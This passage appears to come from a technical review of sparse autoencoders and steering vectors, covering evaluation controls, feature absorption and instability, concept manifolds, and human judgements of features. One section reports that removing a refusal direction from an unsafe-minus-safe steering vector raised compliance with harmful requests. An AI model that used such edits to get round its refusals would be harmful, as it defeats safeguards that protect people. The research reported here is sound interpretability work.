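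Sparse probing did better. Its scores for single features had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. But the test was too easy when the classifier could use 16 features. Nearly every trained SAE then exceeded 99% accuracy, although their average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing in this way because artificial features have no meaning in words.

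A test may also distinguish very different SAEs but fail to distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores varied clearly more between variants than between training runs and checkpoints, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant won in each of the three training runs. A researcher who trained each variant only once would probably have picked a winner by chance.

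Noise in either score also tends to pull the correlation between them towards zero. The true link between interpretability and steering may therefore be stronger than the modest one found in the earlier comparison of 90 SAEs.

### What counts as equal strength

When researchers compare two ways of steering, one may have a larger effect only because it changes the model's activations more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much the conclusion depends on what researchers hold equal. They took pairs of sentences, one calling for "is" and the other for "are", and copied the values of a few SAE features from one sentence into the model's run on the other. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the verb that fits the sentence the values came from.

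For each pair they compared the encoder's feature values with a second set that rebuilds the activations at least as well. The features and their directions were the same in both, so only the values differed. They rescaled the second intervention to match the first in one of four ways:

- Total length: the whole change, over all token positions together, has the same length.
- Length at each position: the change has the same length at every token separately.
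- Output: the next-token probabilities move equally far from those of the unchanged model.
- Output without the answers: the same, but ignoring the tokens "is" and "are".

The last two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a token's probability before the change, q is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. If "is" and "are" start at 0.5 each and end at 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.22.

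The same two interventions can look different or equivalent depending on the control. On 304 new inputs for Llama, their effects differed by 0.181 on average when total length was matched and by 0.021 when the output was matched. The encoder's intervention changed the model's preferred answer on 175 inputs. With total length matched, the second intervention failed to change the answer on 11 of these and changed it on one other input. With the output matched, the two interventions agreed on every input.

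Some of the agreement under output matching comes from the method itself. If "is" and "are" shared all the probability and started at 0.5 each, a divergence of 0.22 would leave only two possible results, 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. Matching the divergence would then nearly fix the effect that the researchers want to compare. Leaving the answers out of the divergence avoids this problem. Compared with no rescaling, this brought the effects closer together in the tests of "is" and "are" but moved them further apart in a similar test with "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs from that test, matching the length at each position gave the closest agreement, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the output and 0.085 for matching the total length.

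Zhang and colleagues did not compare steering vectors with SAE features, but the problem is likely to be at least as large in that comparison because the directions themselves differ. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects if later layers respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other. Instead of picking one strength for both methods, it would be fairer to test each at many strengths and compare how strongly the concept appears at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for truthfulness and sentiment.

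### Controls for steering vectors

Most work on random baselines concerns SAEs, but a difference in means needs them too. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. Turner and colleagues used one matched in length at each token position, and Xu's random vectors failed to produce analogies. This control rules out the possibility that adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. But it is easy to beat, because a random vector may lie mostly in directions that activations hardly vary along and later layers barely use. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random decoder directions to vary in the same way as real activations, and random steering vectors could be drawn the same way.

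A stronger control keeps the texts and shuffles their labels. In the earlier apology example, there are 20 ways to label three of the six texts "apology". The correct labels and their reverse give a difference of length 5, and none of the other 18 gives a length above 3. The correct labels therefore stand out, although six texts are too few for strong evidence. To test steering, a researcher would rescale the vectors from shuffled labels to the length of the real one and see whether they steer as well. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, one such vector did, with a perfect score on contradictions.

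Vectors for unrelated concepts can also test whether a score rises because of a general change in the model's answers. A cooking vector and an apology vector might both make the model chattier, and a chatty answer may be more likely to contain an apology. If the cooking vector raises the apology score nearly as much as the apology vector does, little of the effect is specific to apologies. The judge can also rate apology-steered answers for cooking, much as *SAE-Audit* scores features against the wrong names.

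Each control should get the same search over layers and strengths as the real vector. Trying 26 layers and five strengths gives the real vector 130 chances to find a good score, while a random vector tested at one fixed setting has only one.

None of these controls tests whether the apology vector represents apologies or only the word "sorry". Shuffling the labels breaks the link with both, and a random or cooking vector has little to do with either. A better control for this purpose is a vector for the word alone, built by taking the average activation on texts that use "sorry" without apologising and subtracting the average on texts with neither the word nor an apology. If this vector produces as many apologies as the apology vector at matched strength, the apology vector's effect may come mostly from the word.

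## Concepts with several directions and directions with several concepts

The tests and controls described so far compare one direction with one concept, but a concept may have several directions, and a direction may represent several concepts at once. Researchers have found signs of both in steering vectors and in SAE features.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector affects the output only through the layers that come after it. If a change to the activation doesn't affect those layers' output, a researcher can add that change to the steering vector and the model will write the same text. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this to argue that behaviour alone can't show which direction represents a concept.

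For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each output score. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so a single ignored direction is enough to give infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

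Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only their sum. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) to the activation raises the sum by 2, so all three vectors have the same steering effect. They differ as detectors, because their dot products with the activation (3, 0) are 6, 0 and 15. Comparing their dot products with activations from different texts can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same steering effect.

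The argument has a gap because J differs from prompt to prompt, and the proof needs a v₀ that the later layers ignore on every prompt. As evidence that such a v₀ can exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, they found noticeable variation along only 57 to 63 directions. With one activation per prompt, though, the count could never exceed 199. Later layers may also use a direction even if activations vary little along it, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not proved otherwise.

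Their experiments cover that model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the steered answers to 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors, the average Cohen's d between answers with and without the random vector was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Chance would produce differences of about this size if the two steering vectors had exactly the same effect.

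This is weaker support than it looks, because the added vector has length 1 however long v is. If v had length 5, the combined vector would have a cosine of 0.98 with v, so we would expect it to behave much like v. In another check, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as v and measured the change in the next-token scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and the addition moved them by a further 40.9. In Llama, the distances were 119.1 and 64.4. So these additions did affect what the later layers computed.

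The researchers point out that the additions moved the scores 27–53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance for formality in Llama is √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4, and the reported distance is 136.6. So the comparison is not evidence that vectors at right angles to v move the scores less than other random vectors do.

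Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference in means with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their scores differed little, with d below 0.27 for every trait. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. Vectors that point in roughly opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions, so the similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. In a further test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noise should usually make d smaller, because d divides by the spread of the scores.

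These experiments therefore support the general conclusion only weakly. The trained vectors described earlier support it better, since they did the same task despite very low cosine similarities with one another. Venkatesh and Kurapath object only to inferring "this vector is how the model represents formality" from "this vector makes the model formal", and they don't deny that steering works.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

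An SAE can divide a concept among several features even when the model has one direction for it. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad one, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both and use them together, so this kind of splitting does little harm.

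Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another of these SAEs has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a small component for starting with S. Its cosine with the direction of a probe for the letter is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributes about as much of the letter's direction.

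The model relies on the letter's component in the direction of the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues found that setting this feature to zero changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the letter's component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have the directions s and t, which are perpendicular and of length 1, and the word "short" has the activation s + t. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at a value of 1 to reconstruct this activation, so the values sum to 2. If the second feature's direction is instead (s + t)/√2, that feature can reconstruct the activation alone, at a value of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, provided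 that the encoder keeps the first feature at 0 on this word.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. But when one occurred only with another, the broader feature did not activate whenever the narrower one was active. A hierarchy of concepts is therefore enough to cause absorption, even if every concept has exactly one direction.

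They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features do not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes their place. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes an SAE designed for hierarchies, still uses their tests for splitting and absorption.

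Absorption could affect an apology feature in the same way. Announcements of train delays nearly always apologise, so an SAE might build the apology into a feature for such announcements and leave the general apology feature inactive on them. The general feature would then fail the response test in an ordinary setting, and its top texts would not reveal the gap. Its decoder direction could still be good for steering, since the broader feature's direction stayed correct in the artificial experiment. A difference in means avoids the problem because it uses the activation itself, which still contains the apology component.

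### Features that change when the SAE is retrained

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

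*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports how often SAE features reappear across training runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training helped, but even after ten billion tokens around 8% of features almost never reappeared.

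The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. So a feature that doesn't reappear across runs is more likely to follow a fragment of wording, and it's a poor choice for representing a concept. A feature that does reappear can still follow wording, since a feature for the word "sorry" could return in every run.

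The unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, so they were not random noise either. In an artificial test, the researchers placed 20 of 100 known directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably but found different directions within the plane on each run. In GPT-2, the shared region has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The artificial test shows one way instability can arise, but the researchers don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

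### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts may need more than one direction because of their structure. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, years, colours and days of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. When they gradually moved activations from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly.

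Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding one unit of the Wednesday direction to Monday gives (0.78, 0.97), which lies exactly in Tuesday's direction, at 1.25 times the normal distance from the centre. Adding five units gives (−0.11, 4.87), which is closer to Wednesday's direction but at almost five times the normal distance. Pushing in a single direction therefore either stops at the wrong day or leaves the circle. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one reason steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle.

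An SAE can represent such a circle in several ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of features is active for every day, and their values together give the position on the circle.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch of the circle, with hardly any overlap.
- Dilution: many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on one layer of Llama and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold well took many more features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had features for the decade and features for a particular last digit, which fired on every tenth year.

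This would also explain some of the differences between training runs, since there are many equally good ways to cover a circle with overlapping features. It also changes what counts as a failed match. A feature that fires only on Tuesday is a good match for the everyday concept "Tuesday" but a poor one for "day of the week", so a researcher who wants the broader concept has to find the whole group of features.

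The group is hard to find from the features' directions, because features that cover different parts of the same curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with statistics on which features fire together and which exclude one another. Their method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. They call the approach a workaround, and admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

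### When science is usually good news

Concepts that often occur together pose the opposite problem, because a method may find one direction for both. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science. If half the sentences are positive and half are about science, a correlation of 0.5 means the two labels agree in 75% of sentences, and 0.9 means 95%.

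The researchers trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for the feature that best followed each concept. Probes did better than SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9, although their results began to decline above 0.5. Among the SAEs, a design trained on differences between pairs of activations did best or close to best, and higher correlations barely affected it. Most SAE features followed only one concept, but recovering a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features.

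These results suggest that a researcher could steer one concept without the other. To test this, Mueller and colleagues clamped the best feature for each concept to five times its highest value and measured every concept with probes on the last layer. They define selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
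|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The scores look worse than they are because the denominator sums the side effects on every label value outside the concept being steered. There are 11 values in all (two each for voice and tense, three for sentiment and four for subject), so the sum covers seven to nine of them. A feature that affected everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a score of 0.45, the average side effect is about a quarter to a third as large as the intended effect, which is still a lot for someone who wants to change a text's subject without changing its tone.

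Making science and positive sentiment coincide more often did not consistently make steering less selective, and in four of the six comparisons the score rose. One reason may be that only the probes and SAEs were trained on the correlated sentences. The language models did not change, so any links they already had between concepts were present at every correlation level. The scores are also averages over all the concepts, so they could hide a change that affected only science and sentiment.

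Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects come from each feature on its own. They saw nothing like the damage from suppressing three Qwen features jointly, but a sentiment probe would not detect that kind of damage, such as a recipe full of invented codes. The study covers only four concepts, in simple generated sentences. It steers only with SAE features, so it doesn't show whether steering vectors would be more selective.

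### Taking a steering vector apart

A difference in means can easily contain several concepts. Xu's analogy vector, for example, also contained the word "imagine". Mayne and colleagues found in 2024 that using an ordinary SAE to separate these concepts gives misleading results, because a steering vector is unlike the activations the SAE was trained on and may contain negative amounts of features.

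When an SAE leaves out a negative amount of one feature, it can also include a false positive amount of another. In one SAE, a feature fired strongly on the prompts without corrigible behaviour and not on those with it, so the steering vector should contain a negative amount of that feature. The feature's direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of a second feature, so subtracting 5 units of the first adds 4.1 to the dot product with the second. The SAE returned the second feature as part of the steering vector, although that feature rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

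*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, from September 2026, describes an SAE trained on steering vectors. The researchers matched each activation from a text with the concept to the most similar activation from a text without it, then subtracted the second from the first. Each difference is a small steering vector, and they trained an SAE with 16 features on thousands of them. A steering vector is therefore the kind of input this SAE was trained on. Its feature values still can't be negative, but it can learn a separate direction for anything that the concept's texts have less of.

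One vector was the difference in means between medical questions and answers and general instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the SAE divided this difference into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The concepts that each direction added to different answers had an average similarity of 0.329, compared with 0.205 for the undivided difference. The separated directions were more consistent on average than the undivided difference in seven of eight settings.

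Part of that gain comes from selection, because language models first discarded directions that seemed irrelevant, redundant or hard to interpret. The same filter also improved a random sample of the small steering vectors. Some of the remaining directions are consistent but concern wording rather than meaning, such as one in Llama labeled "Frequent use of the word 'patients'".

A second experiment is more informative because it changes what the vector does. The researchers built a vector from unsafe answers minus safe ones, and found that it also contained a direction for calling a request illegal or withholding details. They removed that direction and measured how fully the steered model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier Qwen layer the score rose from 0.057 to 0.352. In the other three settings it rose from 0.020 to 0.046, from 0.014 to 0.084 and from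 0.006 to 0.008. Part of the original vector therefore seems to have reduced compliance, although the effect is large in only one setting.

### Strengthening a vector with SAE features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an ordinary SAE to improve a steering vector rather than explain it. They run the activations from both sets of texts through the SAE, which avoids giving it input unlike its training data, the cause of misleading results in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. For each feature, they divide the difference between its mean values on the two sets by the sum of its variances, then select the k features with the highest results. They multiply the values of these features by a number m between 10 and 100, decode, add the reconstruction error back and compute the steering vector from the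 altered activations.

Because the decoder is linear and the error is added back, the result for a difference in means is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (mean of fᵢ on H⁺ − mean of fᵢ on H⁻) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected features. The method is called denoising, but it removes nothing from v. It adds a large amount of the selected SAE directions, so that everything else becomes a smaller share of the vector. The new vector is a mixture of the two kinds of direction.

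Zhao and colleagues tested it on six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the share of 50 answers that show the concept with steering minus the share that show it without steering.

| Concept | Difference in means | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of the user | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% |
| Preference for quick rewards | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
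| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% |

The abstract gives the improvement as 4–16% (percentage points), but for corrigibility it is only 2 points. With 50 prompts, 2 points is one answer and 16 points is eight. The same method improved the vectors from linear probes by 4 to 14 points. The new method did better in all 12 comparisons, which makes pure chance unlikely, but some of the gain may come from tuning, because Zhao and colleagues tried up to seven values of k and five of m, and the plain vectors have neither setting.

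Zhao and colleagues also did the reverse, amplifying features outside the selected group. Success generally fell, as it should if those features carry mostly noise, but in some cases it hardly changed. They suggest that the selection had missed some features relevant to the concept, as one would expect if an SAE spreads a concept over many features.

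## Comparing models' concepts with people's

The last of the five tests for a direction is whether it agrees with people, and researchers rarely run it. In most experiments so far, a language model wrote the labels, the test texts or the ratings, so a high score shows that a direction fits the concept as another model applies it. A few studies have instead asked people or used categories that people made.

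### Round objects, by size and by kind

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from psychology. A participant sees a reference item and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference in size or in kind. All 46 items are roughly round, and each is either a plant or an artefact. In every trial, one of the two options is closer to the reference in size and the other is closer in kind. In an invented example, if the reference is a tennis ball and the options are an orange and a golf ball, the orange is closer in size and the golf ball is closer in kind.

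The researchers put the same questions to two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the prompting conditions, the question named size or kind, with or without worked examples. Three other methods changed the activation at the last token of the prompt:

- DiffMean contrasted prompts about one dimension with prompts about the other.
- A task vector is the activation at the end of a prompt whose examples follow one dimension without naming it. It replaced the activation in a new prompt.
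- The SAE method added the decoder direction of the feature with the highest value on prompts about the dimension.

From at least 2,500 judgements per method, Studdiford and colleagues built a two-dimensional map on which items judged more similar lie closer together. They did the same for people, then compared the maps by squared Procrustes correlation. This measure shifts, rotates or flips, and resizes one map until its points lie as close as possible to the same items on the other. Then

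r² = 1 − (sum of squared distances that remain) / (sum of squared distances of the human map's points from its centre)

Here is an invented case with four items.

| Item | People judging size | Model using only size | Model using only kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cherry | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Football | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pumpkin | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

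Doubling the size-only map leaves each point 1 away from its counterpart, so the remaining sum of squares is 4. The human map's own sum of squares is 20, so r² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The kind-only map leaves each point 2 away, so its r² is 1 − 16/20 = 0.2.

When the question named neither size nor kind, the models' maps had an r² of 0.50 with people's kind map and 0.02 with their size map. Two random maps of 46 items would have an average r² of about 0.03, so the unsteered models' maps partly matched how people sort these objects by kind but matched how they sort them by size no better than chance.

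Prompting gave the most accurate answers, sometimes as accurate as people's. DiffMean, task vectors and SAE features trailed it by almost the same amount (regression coefficients of −0.30, −0.29 and −0.29). No method produced a map that matched people's well, especially for size. According to the abstract, prompting also matched people's maps best, but for size only the prompt without examples did.

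The SAE results are the weakest part of the study. They cover only the 9B model, because the researchers had no readily available SAEs for the larger one. The method chose the feature with the highest value on prompts about size without subtracting its value on prompts about kind, so that feature may fire on every prompt of this form. The paper also gives no steering strength for the feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on the same model. A better-chosen feature at a suitable strength might have done better.

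### More accurate and less like people

A model can answer more questions correctly than people do and still have a map less like theirs. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people can't fully ignore kind when they judge size, while a well-prompted model can. When matching the tennis ball by size, some people might pick the golf ball because both are balls, while a model that uses only size would pick the orange every time. The model would be more accurate, but its map would lack the separation between plants and artefacts that people's judgements produce, as the size-only model's map does in the table.

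More accurate steering also did not always match people more closely. With task vectors, the 27B model was more accurate than the 9B model, but its r² with people was lower (0.095 versus 0.295). In the 27B model, DiffMean was about as accurate as the task vector but had a higher r² of 0.441.

The errors in this task can't confirm that kind influences people's size judgements, because every wrong answer about size is the right answer about kind, so even a careless guess looks like an influence of kind. Trials in which both options are of the same kind would provide a baseline. If people make far fewer errors on those trials at the same difference in size, kind is probably causing the extra errors.

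Whether a low r² counts against a direction depends on what the direction is supposed to match. A direction for size should take the kind of object into account if it is meant to match people's judgments, but not if it is meant to match physical measurements.

### Feature hierarchies and the ImageNet classes

People also arrange concepts in hierarchies, with robins under birds and birds under animals. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such structure in six SAE designs, using activations from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the image tokens of Gemma 4. They listed the requirements for a good hierarchy and turned each into a score. They used a human taxonomy, the class hierarchy of the ImageNet-1k photo collection, to check two of the scores, but did not compare any SAE with such a taxonomy.

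For most designs, they made one feature the parent of another if it was active on at least 90% of the images that activated the other, counting strong activations more. The two scores that they checked are:

- Abstractness, the share of parent–child links in which the child's images resemble one another more than the parent's do.
- Sibling similarity, the average cosine between the typical images of a parent's children.

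Treating membership of an ImageNet class as a feature's activation gave an abstractness score of 0.94 and a sibling similarity score of 0.86, so a human hierarchy does well on both measures. But a hierarchy that people would not accept can also score well. In an SAE trained on CLIP, a feature for "pool" was the parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Photos of billiards tables resemble one another more than a mixture of tables and swimming pools does, so the link from "pool" to billiards should pass the abstractness test. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on images paired with text, where the word "pool" is used for both swimming pools and billiards. A surface cue such as a shared word can therefore shape features even when the SAE is given only images.

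In a standard TopK SAE, about a third of the features fitted into a hierarchy. Most designs had few features beyond the second level. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE trained at several levels of sparsity at once. On CLIP, 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features were at the third level or deeper. The design with a built-in hierarchy did badly on abstractness because many of its child features didn't match a clear concept.

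All the designs also showed a milder form of absorption, in which the parent feature weakens as a more specific child feature strengthens, but does not turn off. A researcher who used the value of a "bird" feature to measure how clearly an image shows a bird would get low readings for some images that show a robin very clearly.

Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people. A direct test would match features to ImageNet classes and count how many of the SAE's links also occur in the human hierarchy.

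### Asking people about features

People can judge a feature without any label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed raters five short passages with some tokens highlighted in each, and asked them to find the one that didn't activate a given feature. Across 56 features from a small language model, people chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their success rate was 78% for passages with the highest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

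Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves, and the test shows only that people can see some pattern. A feature for the word "sorry" would do very well on it, because the highlighting would mark that word in four of the passages.

In a harder test, *SAEExplainer* (2026) had three annotators read a feature's label and choose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. With labels from the paper's own method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 features, where guessing would give 25. The test checks whether a label is precise enough to rule out similar texts that don't activate the feature. If a feature responded to a particular word and its label named that word, the label would rightly pass.

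*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that a feature can fail to activate on texts that people judge indistinguishable from those that activate it. A language model wrote new texts to resemble those that activate a feature, and some of them did not activate it. Human annotators compared 62 of these failures with the feature's real examples, without knowing whether each new text had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the new texts that did activate the feature.

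So people would group many texts with a feature's examples even though the feature misses them. All these features had labelling scores of at least 0.9, so a feature can have a very good label and still fail the response test. The experiment doesn't show how often such failures occur, because the researchers chose texts that had failed. The annotators saw 102 texts, so the two comparison groups together had only 40, too few for the difference between 79% and 83% to mean much.

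### Automatic judges of labels

In several papers, people repeat part of the work that a language model normally does in a labelling test. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted whether passages activate a feature, each making 450 predictions across 30 features. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74. The correlation can be low despite this agreement because each annotator made only about 15 predictions per feature. A single different answer therefore moves a feature's score by about seven percentage points, which is easily enough to change its rank among features that all score well.

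Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and the model's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. The features were generally easier for people to interpret than for the model, so the automatic scores were, if anything, too low.

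The choice of language model as judge can matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated explanations of what activates each of 40 features and how the feature affects the output. The automatic scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, and agreed with them on 95% and 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. When a second language model scored 250 features, it agreed with the first on only 80.4% of these decisions. The samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an explanation near the pass mark may well pass with one judge and fail with another.

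*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025), which proposes labels based on a feature's effects, tests whether a language model can replace people in matching such labels to texts. For each of 100 features, three graduate students chose which of three sets of texts fitted the label. The model passed against all three students, although the test has a margin of 0.15, which allows a model to pass even if it does somewhat worse than a student.

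### Automatic judges of steered text

Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students to test whether GPT-4o-mini, which rates steered answers in AxBench, favours some steering methods more than people would. The students tended to give higher scores than the model on some ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence of a bias but say the trial was too small to settle the question.

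Besides the biography of Walt Disney as a bird, they also collected other answers that got 0 for the concept despite being on or near the right topic. Steered towards "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. Steered towards "Spain", it wrote a code comment in Spanish. Steered towards "cavalry", it added a horse to an explanation of the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat".

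Some of these zeros may be right. A horse isn't cavalry, and AxBench's concept rating depends on whether a text includes the concept naturally, which the answer about a house made of "hypertrophy" doesn't. The house and code answers would have scored 0 overall anyway, because the first got 0 for fluency and the second got 0 for following the instruction. The cavalry answer got 1 for both other ratings, so a 1 for the concept would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge a few rated examples, which could at least make clear how close a related topic has to be to count.

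Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of steered text for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, recruiting 190 native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) had already used its own researchers as human raters to compare methods of steering emotion, though Diallo and colleagues call their study the first human evaluation of activation steering.

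The vectors came from Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. For each emotion, the researchers computed a difference in means against the other categories and added it at every layer of a Llama 3 model, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read 48 answers to one prompt and rated each for all six emotions from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the emotion the researchers steered towards.

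| Emotion | Comments used | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People noticed the intended emotion in five of the six cases, all except surprise. Fear and disgust had far fewer comments than surprise but showed the largest effects, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then declined. Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand, and the researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15.

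The automatic ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, which Diallo and colleagues consider high enough to use them in place of human ratings. But the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so in at least one case the automatic and human ratings hardly agreed.

For emotion, the researchers used a separate classifier, and its results for anger differed from people's. As steering towards anger increased, people's anger ratings more than tripled, while the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A researcher with only the classifier's scores might have relabelled the anger vector "disgust".
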